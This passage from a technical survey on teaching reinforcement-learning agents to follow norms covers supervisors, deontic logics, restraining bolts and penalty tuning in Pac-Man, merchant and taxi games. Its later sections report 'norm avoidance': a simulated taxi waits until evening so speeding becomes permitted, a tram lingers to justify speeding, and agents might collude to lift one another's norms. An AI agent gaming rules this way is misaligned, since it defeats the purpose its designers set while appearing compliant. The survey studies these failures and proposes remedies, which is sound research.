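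| Weak compliance | Goes through both dangerous areas, handing over its goods in each |
| Normative supervisor | Crosses the first area, hands over its ore there, then takes the safe route to the market and collects wood on the way |

Only the supervisor produced the intended behaviour. Weak compliance led the merchant into the second area because that route offered more to collect. The merchant lost its goods to the bandits there, but it had already earned points for collecting them.

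LTL has trouble with this case because a formula only divides paths into acceptable and unacceptable ones, while a pacifist should prefer crossing no dangerous areas to crossing one, and one to two. Whether crossing one area is acceptable also depends on the alternatives. It is right if there is no way around the area and wrong if there is, but a formula that describes a single path contains no information about other routes. A designer who knew the map could add "never enter the second area" by hand, but a new map would need a new formula.

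The supervisor can handle the case because it compares the actions available at each step and chooses the lesser evil only when none of them complies. Once the merchant is in danger, the duty to negotiate applies. But if the safe route had branched off several cells earlier, the supervisor could have let the merchant miss it and then have to enter the second area.

### Other ways to express the same norms

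Neufeld and colleagues suggest training the agent with multi-objective reinforcement learning, so that it aims for full compliance where possible and weak compliance elsewhere. Penalties could also express this preference, since two violations would be penalised more than one. They also suggest linear dynamic logic over finite traces, an extension of LTL in which weak compliance is easier to express. But a formula in that logic still only accepts or rejects a path, so the logic alone would not be enough for the pacifist.

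Answer set programming can rank outcomes directly. Hatschka and colleagues gave each norm in their version of the Pac-Man supervisor a weight and a level. They also worked through a classic example about a holiday cottage. The cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A fence is allowed if the cottage is by the sea.

The rule about white fences looks like an exception, as if it meant "there may be a fence if it is white". Hatschka and colleagues explain why that reading is wrong. It would make a white fence as good as no fence, which is the same mistake as weak compliance makes with gentle murder. In their program, the ban on fences therefore remains in force and carries its own penalty. A separate penalty applies if there is a fence and the solver doesn't conclude that it must be white:

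- With no fence, there is no penalty.
- With a white fence, there is one penalty, for breaking the ban.
- With a fence of another colour, there are two.

The seaside rule is a genuine exception, so it removes both penalties. When Hatschka and colleagues added the facts that the cottage was by the sea and had a fence, the program no longer derived that the fence had to be white.

Weights can also express how several norms compare with one. If three minor duties together matter as much as one major duty, the major duty gets three times the weight of each minor one. But the designers have to choose the weights, and the method assumes that any two norms can be compared. Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for every set of norms.

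Two works deal with another standard puzzle, Chisholm's paradox. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. The simplest deontic logic then implies both that Jones ought to tell them and that he ought not to. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) avoids the contradiction by treating norms as constraints that can be overridden. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) avoids it by requiring every derived obligation to be consistent with the facts. Since Jones isn't going, the logic doesn't derive an obligation to go, and only the duty not to tell the neighbours remains.

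These methods help determine what an agent ought to do once it has broken a norm, but they don't by themselves help it plan ahead. Hatschka and colleagues give the example of a duty to keep a child dry. The agent must avoid pouring water on the child, and it may also have to keep the child indoors before it starts to rain. For norms like this, they suggest extending answer set programming with temporal logic.

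## Normative restraining bolts: penalising violations instead of blocking actions

An agent can learn to plan with norms in mind if they are part of its training. The normative supervisor looks only one step ahead and runs its theorem prover at every step, so the researchers at TU Wien who built it began to build the norms into training instead.

### The supervisor as a judge

In the 2022 paper, Neufeld kept the prover but stopped blocking actions during training. The agent can take any action, and the prover determines whether the norms forbid it in the current state. If they do, the agent receives a penalty through a separate reward signal. The agent learns two estimates for each action, $Q_x$ for the task and $Q_N$ for the penalties to come. Since $Q_N$ covers future steps, a move towards a corridor between two scared ghosts can get a low $Q_N$ well before Pac-Man has to eat one.

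Neufeld tried two ways of combining the estimates. One keeps only the actions with the best $Q_N$ and picks the one with the highest $Q_x$ among them. The other picks the action with the highest weighted sum, $Q_x+wQ_N$.

Doubling the penalty doubles every policy's expected total, so the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies have the lowest total. If the norms have strict priority, the penalty can therefore be any positive size. With the weighted sum, the designer still has to find a large enough $w$, and halving the penalty has the same effect as halving $w$.

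In the miniature maze with one ghost, both versions learned the same policy. The table shows the results of 1,000 games played after training on 9,000 games.

| Training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Task and norms | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Task only | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0.000 |
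| Task and norms | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Training with penalties prevented five-sixths of the violations, and adding the supervisor prevented nearly all the rest. The combination also won the most games. Its one violation was an accident in which Pac-Man and the ghost met on the power pellet.

In the larger maze, an agent trained with the weighted sum ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games. With the supervisor, an agent trained only for the task ate 43. Combining weighted-sum training with the supervisor reduced the number to 21. The version that gave the norms strict priority failed in this maze because Pac-Man stayed at its starting point, where it could never break a norm.

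### Counting violations

The 2022 method gave an action the same penalty however many norms it broke. As a result, the pacifist merchant fought the bandits inside a dangerous area, where it ought to negotiate. Every action there counted as a violation, so fighting carried no extra penalty, and it brought more reward than handing over the goods.

Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, solved this by having the prover count the unfulfilled obligations for each action. The agent then narrows down its options in three stages:

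1. It keeps the actions that lead to the fewest expected non-compliant steps from now on.
2. Among these, it keeps the ones that break the fewest norms immediately.
3. It takes the remaining action with the highest value for the task.

The merchant now handed over its goods. On another map, it entered one dangerous area because the way around it led through two others. A filter that looks only one step ahead would have sent it through those two.

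However, the first stage counts the steps in which norms are broken rather than the number of norms broken, so an agent would choose to break five norms in one step over one norm in each of two steps.

Neufeld also removed the prover from the training loop. A program runs it beforehand on every combination of relevant labels and actions and stores the counts in a table. For the merchant, building the table took 484 milliseconds and cut the time for 3,000 training episodes from 4.5 seconds to 0.02, so it saves time overall after about 330 episodes. But the number of label combinations doubles with each additional label, and the logic still cannot express deadlines.

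### Why rewarding obedience fails

Temporal logic can express deadlines, and *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) had already described a method for training agents with it. The method is named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. A restraining bolt is a list of formulas, each with a reward that the agent receives when its behaviour satisfies the formula. The formulas use LTL over finite traces (LTLf), which has the same operators as LTL but applies to sequences that end, such as a training episode.

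Rewarding compliance works badly for conditional norms. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an article about the later work on bolts, gives the example of a rule that cars must stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing. When there are no pedestrians, a car satisfies the rule whatever it does. If it earns a reward for each such step, it can collect more reward by making its journey longer.

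*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) gives an example in which no reward works. A merchant is forbidden to cut wood and receives a reward $r$ for every step in which it obeys. The merchant also gets 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for delivering it. The discount factor is 0.9.

- Cutting down a tree brings 50 points at once and 100 points six steps later, which are worth 53.14 after discounting. It costs the merchant one reward of $r$. To make the merchant obey, $r$ must therefore be more than 103.14.
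- The merchant can also stay in a dangerous area and make 15 futile attempts to escape, collecting $r$ each time. To make it finish its journey instead, $r$ must be less than 59.99.

No number meets both conditions. A different discount factor might help, but the designers may already have tuned it for the task.

### How a normative restraining bolt works

Neufeld and colleagues therefore reversed the method. In a normative restraining bolt, each formula describes a violation, and the agent loses points when the formula becomes true, so it gains nothing by waiting. The idea follows the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as something whose breach necessarily brings a sanction.

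The method covers three kinds of obligation. Here $\alpha$ is what the norm requires, $\beta$ is the condition that triggers it, and $\delta$ is the deadline.

| Obligation | Formula for a violation |
|---|---|
| Do $\alpha$ whenever $\beta$ holds | $F(\beta\wedge\neg\alpha)$ |
| After $\beta$, achieve $\alpha$ before $\delta$ | $F(\beta\wedge(\neg\alpha\;U\;\delta))$ |
| After $\beta$, keep $\alpha$ true until $\delta$ | $F(\beta\wedge(\neg\delta\;U\;\neg\alpha))$ |

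A program turns each formula into an automaton. For example, if a merchant who has been at home must then visit the market before sunset, the automaton needs three states: no visit due, visit due, and norm violated. It moves to "visit due" when the merchant is at home, and back to "no visit due" when the merchant reaches the market in time. If the sun sets first, it moves to "norm violated" and the merchant loses 50 points.

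After a violation, the automaton returns to its starting state so that it can detect another. If the norm requires something to stay true until a deadline, the automaton returns to its previous state instead, because the duty still applies.

The agent learns from the state of the environment and the states of all the automata. It can therefore tell whether a visit is due and learn that the penalty at sunset depends on its earlier actions. Finding an automaton's next state takes only a table lookup, so there is no need for a theorem prover.

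The formulas can also mention actions directly, which avoids having to describe an action such as sounding a horn by what is true before and after it.

### A bolt for the pacifist merchant

The pacifist merchant's bolt has two formulas:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\psi_1&=F\,\text{danger} && \text{penalty } 5\\
\psi_2&=F(\text{danger}\wedge\text{attacked}\wedge\neg\text{unload}) && \text{penalty } 120
\end{aligned}
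$$

The penalties for a single step add up as follows:

| What the merchant does | Norms broken | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out of danger | None | 0 |
| Unloads its goods when attacked in a dangerous area | The ban on danger | 5 |
| Fights when attacked in a dangerous area | The ban and the duty to negotiate | 125 |

Unlike a single LTL formula, separate penalties can rank full compliance first, a violation with amends second, and a double violation last. They also make crossing two dangerous areas worse than crossing one.

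The ranking affects behaviour only if the penalties outweigh what the merchant gains by breaking the norms. Unloading means giving up valuable goods, so the penalty for not unloading has to be large. A much smaller penalty was enough to keep the merchant away from the extra resources in the second dangerous area.

After 5,000 training episodes, the merchant unloaded its goods in the first area, which it couldn't avoid, and went around the second. The researchers had set up the game so that the merchant had to keep moving towards the market. They note that without the automaton's reset, it would have entered the second area too, because after its first violation it would have faced the same punishment either way.

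Exceptions work by refunding the penalty. In another test, the merchant lost 100 points for cutting wood but got 100 back if it had no wood yet, and it cut down exactly one tree. The refund has to match the penalty, since a larger one would reward the merchant for cutting wood when permitted.

With a bolt, the designers have to do work that the supervisor's prover did for them. They must write out each exception, and they have no constitutive norms from which a program could derive that unloading counts as negotiating.

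### Calculating the penalties

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan had found the penalties of 5 and 120 by trial and error. Their 2025 paper, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, presents a way to calculate them and won a distinguished paper award at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). In their ordered normative restraining bolt, the designers rank the norms and a program finds the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking.

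Each norm becomes a separate objective, with a reward of −1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If $R$ is the task reward, $V_i$ is 1 when the agent violates norm $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $r_i$ is the penalty for that norm, the combined reward is

$$R'=R-\sum_i r_iV_i$$

The calculation has three steps:

1. An algorithm called convex hull value iteration finds the policies that are optimal for at least one choice of penalties. For each, it gives the expected task reward and the expected violations of every norm.
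2. The program selects the policy with the fewest violations of the highest-ranked norm. It breaks ties by the next norm, and so on, with the task last.
3. A linear program finds the smallest penalties that make this policy better than all the others by a small margin.

As an invented example, suppose that reaching the market by sunset ranks above avoiding danger, and the merchant has three possible policies:

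| Policy | Missed deadlines | Dangerous areas entered | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near home | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross one area | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Cross two areas | 0 | 2 | 60 |

The ranking selects the policy of crossing one area. Let $r_1$ be the penalty for missing the deadline, $r_2$ the penalty for entering a dangerous area, and 1 the required margin. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
20-r_2&\ge 60-2r_2+1 &&\Rightarrow\quad r_2\ge 41\\
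20-r_2&\ge -r_1+1 &&\Rightarrow\quad r_1\ge r_2-19
\end{aligned}
$$

The smallest penalties are $r_2=41$ and $r_1=22$. The more important norm gets the smaller penalty because the merchant already has a reason to go to the market. It also got the smaller penalty in the actual game, where the program calculated penalties of 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The trained merchant crossed the first dangerous area to reach the market in time and avoided the second.

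For the pacifist norms, the program computed penalties of 2.9 and 67.7. The penalties chosen by hand were a little less than twice as large as necessary.

Neufeld and colleagues prove four theorems about the method. Two concern norms that don't conflict, meaning that every state offers an action that is best for all of them. In that case, a policy exists that minimises the violations of every norm at once. The other two concern ranked norms, which may conflict. A policy that minimises violations in order of rank always exists, and any policy that is optimal under the calculated penalties does this.

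The theorems count violations after discounting, so later ones matter less. With a discount factor of 0.9, two violations seven steps from now together count as 0.96 of a violation now. An optimal agent could therefore avoid one violation now by committing two later.

Designers can switch a norm off by setting its penalty to zero. They may have to run the linear program again, but not the much slower first step. In a test, the merchant was forbidden to cut wood, but after 15 steps it was allowed to if it had no wood. It left the first tree alone, cut the second, and then obeyed the ban again. The theorems assume a fixed set of norms, so they don't guarantee good behaviour when a norm changes during a journey.

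The calculation also takes a great deal of time and memory, because the number of policies to compare can grow exponentially with the number of states. For the two norms about the deadline and danger, it took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

### Pac-Man with neural networks

In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) adapted the bolts to agents that use neural networks. The existing calculation was infeasible for their version of Pac-Man, and they also objected to strict rankings.

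Under a strict ranking, a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions would never leave the garage, because every trip carries some risk of a collision and staying there carries none. The 2022 Pac-Man agent similarly stayed at its starting point.

They therefore let the designers define a score for the agent's overall behaviour, and search for penalties that produce a high score. Theirs was

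$$\zeta=\frac{\text{average game score}}{\text{highest possible score}}+\sum_i b^{w(i)}\,c_i$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the agent never violates norm $i$ and falls to 0 as violations approach the maximum. The number $w(i)$ is the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms, and $b$ determines how much more each rank counts than the one below. A very large $b$ gives a strict ranking. With a smaller one, a big improvement on a minor norm can justify slightly more violations of a major one. The researchers used $b=10$. Raising it in one test hardly improved compliance with the major norm but led to many more violations of the minor one.

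For each set of norms, a search program tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000 and trained five agents with each combination. The longest training runs took about five hours per agent on one processor core, so a search with runs of that length would take about 2,500 core-hours.

The maze had 55 food pellets, two ghosts and two power pellets. The table shows selected results, averaged over 20 trained agents that each played 10,000 games. The "hungry" norm requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100.

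| Norms | Algorithm | Games won | Average score | Violations per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Deep Q-network | 93% | 869 | 0.009 |
| Vegan, but blue ghosts allowed | Deep Q-network | 90% | 1,214 | 0.053 |
| Hungry | PPO | 83% | 1,441 | 0.056 |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | 82% | 909 | Hungry 0.036; vegan 1.03 |
| Hungry and vegan, with a pause after eating | PPO | 90% | 1,030 | Hungry 0.033; vegan 1.10; pause 0.003 |

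Without norms, a deep Q-network ate 3.7 ghosts per game. In the last two rows, the hungry norm takes priority, so Pac-Man has to eat one ghost, and the best possible result is one vegan violation per game. The duty to pause for a turn after eating a ghost is a contrary-to-duty obligation, and the agent almost always fulfilled it.

The results depended heavily on the choice of algorithm. Under the hungry and vegan norms together, a deep Q-network won only 18 per cent of its games and broke the hungry norm in 41 per cent.

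Some agents learned from images of the game. They violated the vegan norm only 0.0009 times per game, but had more trouble sparing only the orange ghost, because both ghosts turn pale when scared. Training failed when the hungry and vegan norms conflicted, because the penalty for missing the deadline came long after the choices that caused it and the agents didn't learn the connection. Even these agents relied on the game program for the labels that drive the automata. A robot would have to recognise violations from its own sensors, and errors would lead to missing or undeserved penalties.

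The vegan agents ate between 5 and 9 ghosts in 1,000 games, depending on the algorithm, compared with 43 for the hungry policy under the original supervisor. The supervisor was tested in a larger maze, where ghosts are easier to avoid, which makes the improvement more impressive. But the agents also used more powerful learning algorithms, so the bolts may not account for all of the improvement. A closer comparison is OFTEN-DEEPRL, a method for neural networks that plans with an abstract model of the game. It had 0.06 violations per game under the vegan norm and 0.03 when blue ghosts were allowed, so the bolts did better in the first case and about equally well in the second.

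The neural-network version adds all the penalties to a single reward signal because standard software doesn't support several. As a result, designers can no longer switch norms on and off without retraining.

Penalties may also fail if the agent lacks information about the norm. *NormGym* (2026) presents a set of tests in which agents must discover norms through social interaction. It compares deep Q-networks trained with and without penalties of 20 points for a violation and 5 for a collision. The penalties cut one network's success at its task from 100 to 10.7 per cent, while the share of episodes in which it both succeeded and complied rose only from 6.7 to 8 per cent. Its behaviour was consistent with avoiding penalties by waiting. An agent with a bolt has an easier problem, because the automata show it which duties currently apply.

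### Checking the policy before the agent acts

Designers who know the full Markov decision process can look for a compliant policy without letting the agent break any norms. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, do this with expected act utilitarianism, a logic in which an agent ought to bring about whatever holds if it acts with the highest expected value. The content of an obligation can include a probability, for example:

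$$P_{\ge 0.85}(\neg\text{hazard}\;U\;\text{goal})$$

This requires a probability of at least 85 per cent that the agent reaches the goal without passing through the hazard first.

The algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the obligation, then goes through the states one at a time. In each state, it lists the actions that appear to keep the probability high enough and switches to the most valuable one if that raises the expected return. It stops when no such switch is left. The algorithm doesn't require choosing a penalty, and a large task reward isn't supposed to make up for a violation.

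Makarova and Abbas present a proof that the algorithm ends with a compliant policy that cannot be improved by changing it in a single state without breaking the norm. A much better policy may still exist, but reaching it would require changes in several states at once. In one example with six states, the algorithm stopped at a return of 26.03, although the best compliant policy earned 78.71. Trying random changes sometimes helped. For the obligation about the hazard, the algorithm found the optimal policy in 42 of 100 runs with the best setting.

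The proof has a gap, because the algorithm checks a new action assuming that the agent will follow the old policy afterwards. Suppose a robot is certain to reach its goal under the old policy. A new action leaves it where it is with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends it into a dead end. The algorithm calculates a 90 per cent chance of success for this action, which is above the limit. If staying put earns enough reward, the algorithm will switch to the new policy, which repeats the action every time, so the robot never reaches the goal. To be safe, the algorithm would have to check each new policy as a whole.

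With that correction, the method could guarantee, before the agent takes its first step, that the agent will comply, provided the model is accurate. But an obligation of this kind is either satisfied or not, so the method can't rank violations as a bolt does.

### What is lost without a block

An agent with a restraining bolt learns from penalties, so it has to break norms during training. This is harmless in a game or a simulator but may be unacceptable for a robot that learns among people.

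The theorems about restraining bolts concern the optimal policy and its expected number of violations. They don't guarantee that the agent will comply at any particular step, even when a compliant action is available. An agent that has learned only an approximation of the optimal policy may commit more violations than necessary.

Adding a supervisor after training can prevent many of these avoidable violations, as it did in the miniature maze. But it brings back the work of checking every step, unless the designers can compute a table in advance.

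## The taxi: stakeholders who disagree, and agents that make a norm stop applying

The designers of a restraining bolt write out every exception to a norm, so they have to agree on the exceptions, but people often disagree about them. A taxi company may want its cars to speed a little when the roads are empty, while the police accept no exceptions in cities. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) trained a simulated taxi under norms of this kind and found that it had learned to wait until an exception applied.

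The system is called π-NoCCHIO, where π is the usual symbol for a policy and "No" stands for "normative". It combines a learning agent with models of the people who have a say in what the agent does.

### How arguments settle whether a norm holds

Alcaraz calls the model of each stakeholder an avatar. It contains constitutive norms, which turn facts into arguments, and a list of which arguments attack which. During training, a component called the judge takes four steps after each action:

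1. It turns the new state into facts, such as "the taxi is in a city".
2. For each norm, it uses the avatars' rules to build the arguments that these facts support.
3. It joins all the arguments and attacks into one graph, in which the norm itself is also an argument.
4. It works out which arguments survive. If the norm survives and the taxi isn't complying with it, the result is −1. Otherwise it is 0.

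The fourth step uses abstract argumentation, a theory that Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. It uses only the attacks between arguments, not what the arguments mean. The judge first accepts every argument that nothing attacks. It then rejects any argument that an accepted one attacks, and accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected. It repeats this until nothing changes.

In the dissertation's example, the taxi has stopped on a city road at 16:23. There is hardly any traffic, and a car park with free spaces is less than 40 metres away. Three arguments bear on the norm against speeding:

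- The norm itself, "speeding is forbidden".
- The taxi company's argument "there is no traffic", which attacks the norm.
- The police argument "there are no exceptions in cities", which attacks the company's argument.

Nothing attacks the police argument, so it survives. It defeats the company's argument, so nothing attacks the norm any more and the norm holds. The taxi is standing still, so it can't be speeding and the result is 0. On an empty country road, with no other arguments to consider, "there is no traffic" would survive and the norm would not hold.

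The taxi does break the norm against stopping on the road. The company argues that taxis may stop to pick up customers, but that argument fails because there is a car park nearby. The result for this norm is −1, and so is the total for the step.

When two arguments attack each other, the method accepts neither. The judge then uses a fixed ranking of the stakeholders to remove the lower-ranked stakeholder's attack. If the norm's status is still open, the judge treats the norm as not holding, which favours the agent.

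Defeasible rules, like those of the vegan Pac-Man supervisor, can express the same exceptions, but the avatars let each stakeholder supply arguments without first agreeing on a common set of rules. The agent also needs the avatars only during training. The designers can then remove them, which keeps the company's reasoning private, and reconnect them if someone has to investigate an accident.

### Norms first, reward second

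The judge assesses only the state the taxi has reached, so it needs no model of where actions lead. Like Neufeld's 2022 agent, the taxi agent learns about consequences by keeping two estimates for each action, $Q_R$ for future reward and $Q_V$ for future violations. Each violation counts as −1, so the best possible $Q_V$ is 0.

Suppose a customer is waiting by the road in a city with a limit of 50 kilometres an hour, and there is a parking spot nearby. Alcaraz gives these estimates:

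| Action | $Q_R$ | $Q_V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h to the parking spot | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h to the parking spot | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h to the parking spot | 80 | −1 |

Strict lexicographic selection first keeps the actions with the best $Q_V$, which are driving at 30 and at 50. Among these it picks the one with the highest $Q_R$, so the taxi drives at 50. No reward for stopping on the road would be large enough to change that, so the designers don't have to calculate penalties as they do for ordered restraining bolts.

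The weakness of strict selection is that reward matters only when the violation estimates are exactly equal. Suppose two routes carry the same small risk of a violation, but the learned estimates are −0.101 and −0.102. The agent discards the second route even if it would earn 50 points more. A little more training might lower the first estimate to −0.103, and the agent would then switch routes because of noise in the estimates rather than norms or reward.

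How often this happens depends on how the agent stores its estimates. In a table that starts at zero, actions after which the agent can always avoid violations keep an estimate of exactly zero, so they remain tied. With such a table, the problem arises in states where some risk is unavoidable. A neural network's estimates are rarely exactly equal, so with a network the problem could arise in any state.

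Alcaraz's remedy is δ-lexicographic selection, which keeps every action whose $Q_V$ is within a margin δ of the best. Suppose three actions have violation estimates of 0, −0.2 and −1, and rewards of 10, 15 and 20. Strict selection picks the first. With δ = 0.3, the second also qualifies, and the agent picks it because its reward is higher.

Some of Neufeld's agents used a fixed threshold instead, for example keeping all actions with a $Q_V$ of at least −0.3. If every action in a state leads to at least one violation, none reaches that threshold and the selection becomes strict again. A margin measured from the best action still works in such states.

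The margin absorbs errors, but it also lets the agent commit violations to gain reward. Like the delivery drone's risk limit, it applies separately at each step. An agent with δ = 0.3 could accept another 0.3 expected violations at every step, so the margin doesn't limit the total. This follows from the selection rule and is not a finding of the dissertation.

### Four versions of the taxi game

The taxi moves on a 10-by-10 grid of road, pavement and walls. It earns 100 points for taking a passenger to a building and loses 1 point per step, or half a point if it drives fast. It must not drive on the pavement, speed, or stop on the road. It loses 5 points if it picks up the passenger at a parking spot instead of on the road.

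Alcaraz trained an agent with each selection method for 2 million steps, then observed a separate run. He describes the results of both methods together for the first three versions.

| Version | What is different | Strict selection | δ-lexicographic selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | Basic game | No violations; 77 of a possible 79 points | Same |
| Taxi-B | No loss of points before the pick-up, and a bonus for the pick-up | No violations; 140.5 points, the maximum | Same |
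| Taxi-C | A simulated human operator sometimes enforces the speed limit despite an exception | Complied, including when the operator stepped in | Same |
| Taxi-D | A small piece of pavement offers a short cut | Stayed on the road | Took the short cut: one violation, higher reward |

In Taxi-D, the δ-lexicographic agent had a margin of 1. The dissertation describes the strict agent as staying "on the pavement", which must be a slip. In Taxi-A, the agent's clock was too coarse to show when morning was about to turn into day, so the agent stepped back instead of picking up its passenger and lost 2 points.

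These tests show that an agent can learn to obey norms whose exceptions depend on several people's arguments, but not that it does so better than other agents, because Alcaraz compared only two versions of his own agent. The stakeholders' arguments were also few and written by hand. Computing power is unlikely to limit their number, since finding the surviving arguments in a graph of 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks took 6 milliseconds on average.

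### Waiting for the exception

In Taxi-B, the taxi earned the maximum reward without a violation, but it didn't behave as intended. The taxi company's arguments allow speeding in the evening with a passenger on board, because the customer is late by then. There was no penalty for waiting before the pick-up, so the taxi waited until evening and then drove fast.

In *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025) had already named this behaviour norm avoidance, which means obeying the letter of a norm while getting round its purpose. It resembles reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what the designers wanted, except that the loophole is in the norms.

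If an exception to a norm makes more reward available, the agent has an incentive to make the exception apply. In the 2026 Pac-Man experiments of Neufeld and colleagues, the deep Q-network that was allowed to eat blue ghosts ate 1.90 of them per game, out of a possible 2, slightly more than an agent with no norms. An agent trained with PPO ate only 0.73, probably because it had trouble telling the ghosts apart. Eating the blue ghosts was acceptable because the permission had no conditions. But if Pac-Man could have earned the permission by doing something first, the same reward would have encouraged it to do that.

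One of Alcaraz's examples is a self-driving tram that may exceed the speed limit only if it is behind schedule. The tram earns more by carrying more passengers, so it waits at a stop past its departure time, fills up, and then speeds to make up the delay. It never breaks the rule, although the rule was meant for delays the tram couldn't avoid.

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik make a related distinction between a right action and a fitting response. Someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders to look good may be doing the right thing, but they aren't responding to the reason that matters, which is that people are dying. A learning agent has no motives to examine in this way, so Alcaraz looks at what caused the exception and which goals the agent could reach without it.

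### Who caused the exception

According to the definition, a step is norm avoidance if an exception has lifted the norm, the agent does what the norm would otherwise forbid, and the agent has no excuse. There are two excuses:

1. Something other than the agent caused the exception, and the agent can't reach its goal while complying with the norm.
2. The agent caused the exception on a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and no other compliant path to that goal would have left the norm in force.

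As printed, the definition requires both conditions to hold. That can't be the intention, because Alcaraz counts the behaviour as correct in two test cases that meet only one condition.

To apply the definition, the agent has to know whether it caused the exception itself. It learns another estimate, $Q_D(s,a,n)$, which is 0 if norm $n$ is expected to stay in force after action $a$ and −1 if an exception is expected to lift it. The agent is responsible for the exception if it takes action $a$ although some other available action $x$ had a better estimate:

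$$\exists x\in A(s):\quad Q_D(s,x,n)>Q_D(s,a,n)$$

The tram's estimate is 0 for leaving on time and −1 for waiting, so a tram that waits is responsible for its delay. If a fallen tree blocks the track, every action has the same estimate, and the tram isn't responsible. The agent stores this result for the rest of the episode.

The estimate records whether an exception will apply, not how many steps it will last. If it counted the steps on which the norm is lifted, a longer route would raise the count, and the agent would seem responsible merely because it took that route.

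Alcaraz proposes three remedies, all of which use lexicographic selection:

- Lex first minimises violations. It then minimises the cases in which the agent goes against a norm after causing the exception itself, and only then considers reward.
- Lex-C adds two criteria before reward: reaching as many goals as possible, and complying even with norms that an outside cause has lifted.
- Lex-O is like Lex-C but excuses an agent that caused the exception while pursuing another goal by compliant means.

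He tested them in six small environments and compared them with the policy that earns the most reward.

| Situation | Correct behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car at a blocked road with no way round; driving on the pavement is allowed if the road is blocked | Drive on the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same, but there is a longer way round | Take the longer way | No | No | Yes | Yes |
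| A household agent may buy extra power only if it has used less than it needs from a shared pool | Don't use less just to be allowed to buy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same, but the agent uses less because it shares power with neighbours | Share, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
| Tram that could wait for more passengers and then speed | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same, but serving a busy stop is a goal in itself | Wait, keep to the speed limit and shorten the next stop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

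Lex-O was correct in all six cases, Lex-C in five and Lex in four. But Alcaraz built the cases by combining the factors in his own definition, so the perfect score mainly confirms that Lex-O does what the definition requires. He admits that people may disagree about the neighbours, and says they could use Lex-C instead. Unlike Lex, both Lex-C and Lex-O need the designers to supply a list of the agent's goals.

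All six environments are deterministic, so each action has only one possible outcome. In a less predictable environment, the test for responsibility may be as fragile as strict selection, because it too compares learned estimates exactly. If the estimate is −0.101 for leaving on time and −0.102 for waiting briefly for a passenger with a pram, the tram counts as responsible for any later delay, and this stays in its memory. A margin like δ might help, but the six tests don't cover it.

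The dissertation offers only empirical evidence and lists formal guarantees as future work. Alcaraz says that no existing method can ensure that norm avoidance never happens. He also warns that several agents could cooperate to make one another's norms stop applying. The remedies wouldn't detect this, because each agent tracks only the exceptions it caused itself.

### Would blocking actions prevent it?

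Alcaraz writes that norm avoidance is not an issue in safe reinforcement learning, the field that includes shields, because the constraints there usually have no exceptions. The water tank, for example, must never overflow. He didn't test shields or supervisors for norm avoidance, so we have to infer from how they work what happens when their rules have exceptions.

For a shield, the tram's rule would be

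$$G(\text{fast}\rightarrow\text{late})$$

Waiting at the stop doesn't break this rule or make a later violation unavoidable. A shield that interferes as little as possible therefore has to let the tram wait, and then let it speed once it is late. An agent trained with the shield can learn that waiting earns it more reward. The shield would still be enforcing the formula correctly, so the fault would lie in the formula.

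The same reasoning applies to supervisors. In *Normative Narrator*, Neufeld and van Berkel (2026) present a supervisor that counts how many norms each action would break in the current state and passes the agent the actions that would break the fewest. They tested it on another simulated taxi, whose duty to take a passenger to the destination lapses in an emergency, when it has to head for safety. With the supervisor, the taxi always headed for safety when it had to, but it delivered 55 per cent of its passengers, compared with 98 per cent without the supervisor, in part because it spent a long time waiting in safe places.

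The emergency in that game is a hurricane, which a taxi can't cause. Suppose the designers also counted a nearly empty tank as an emergency. Driving past a petrol station breaks no norm, so the supervisor would allow it, and the taxi could avoid an unprofitable trip by running low on fuel. It could learn to do this if it were trained with the supervisor switched on, or with penalties for violations, because it could then learn which situations lift the norm. A policy trained without the norms isn't rewarded for seeking out an exception, though it may reach one by chance. Restraining bolts have the same weakness, because they reverse the penalty whenever the exception applies, even if the agent caused it.

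In each case, the designers would have to change the condition of the exception and leave the prohibition as it is. For the tram, they could write

$$G\big(\text{fast}\rightarrow(\text{late}\wedge\neg\text{overstayed})\big)$$

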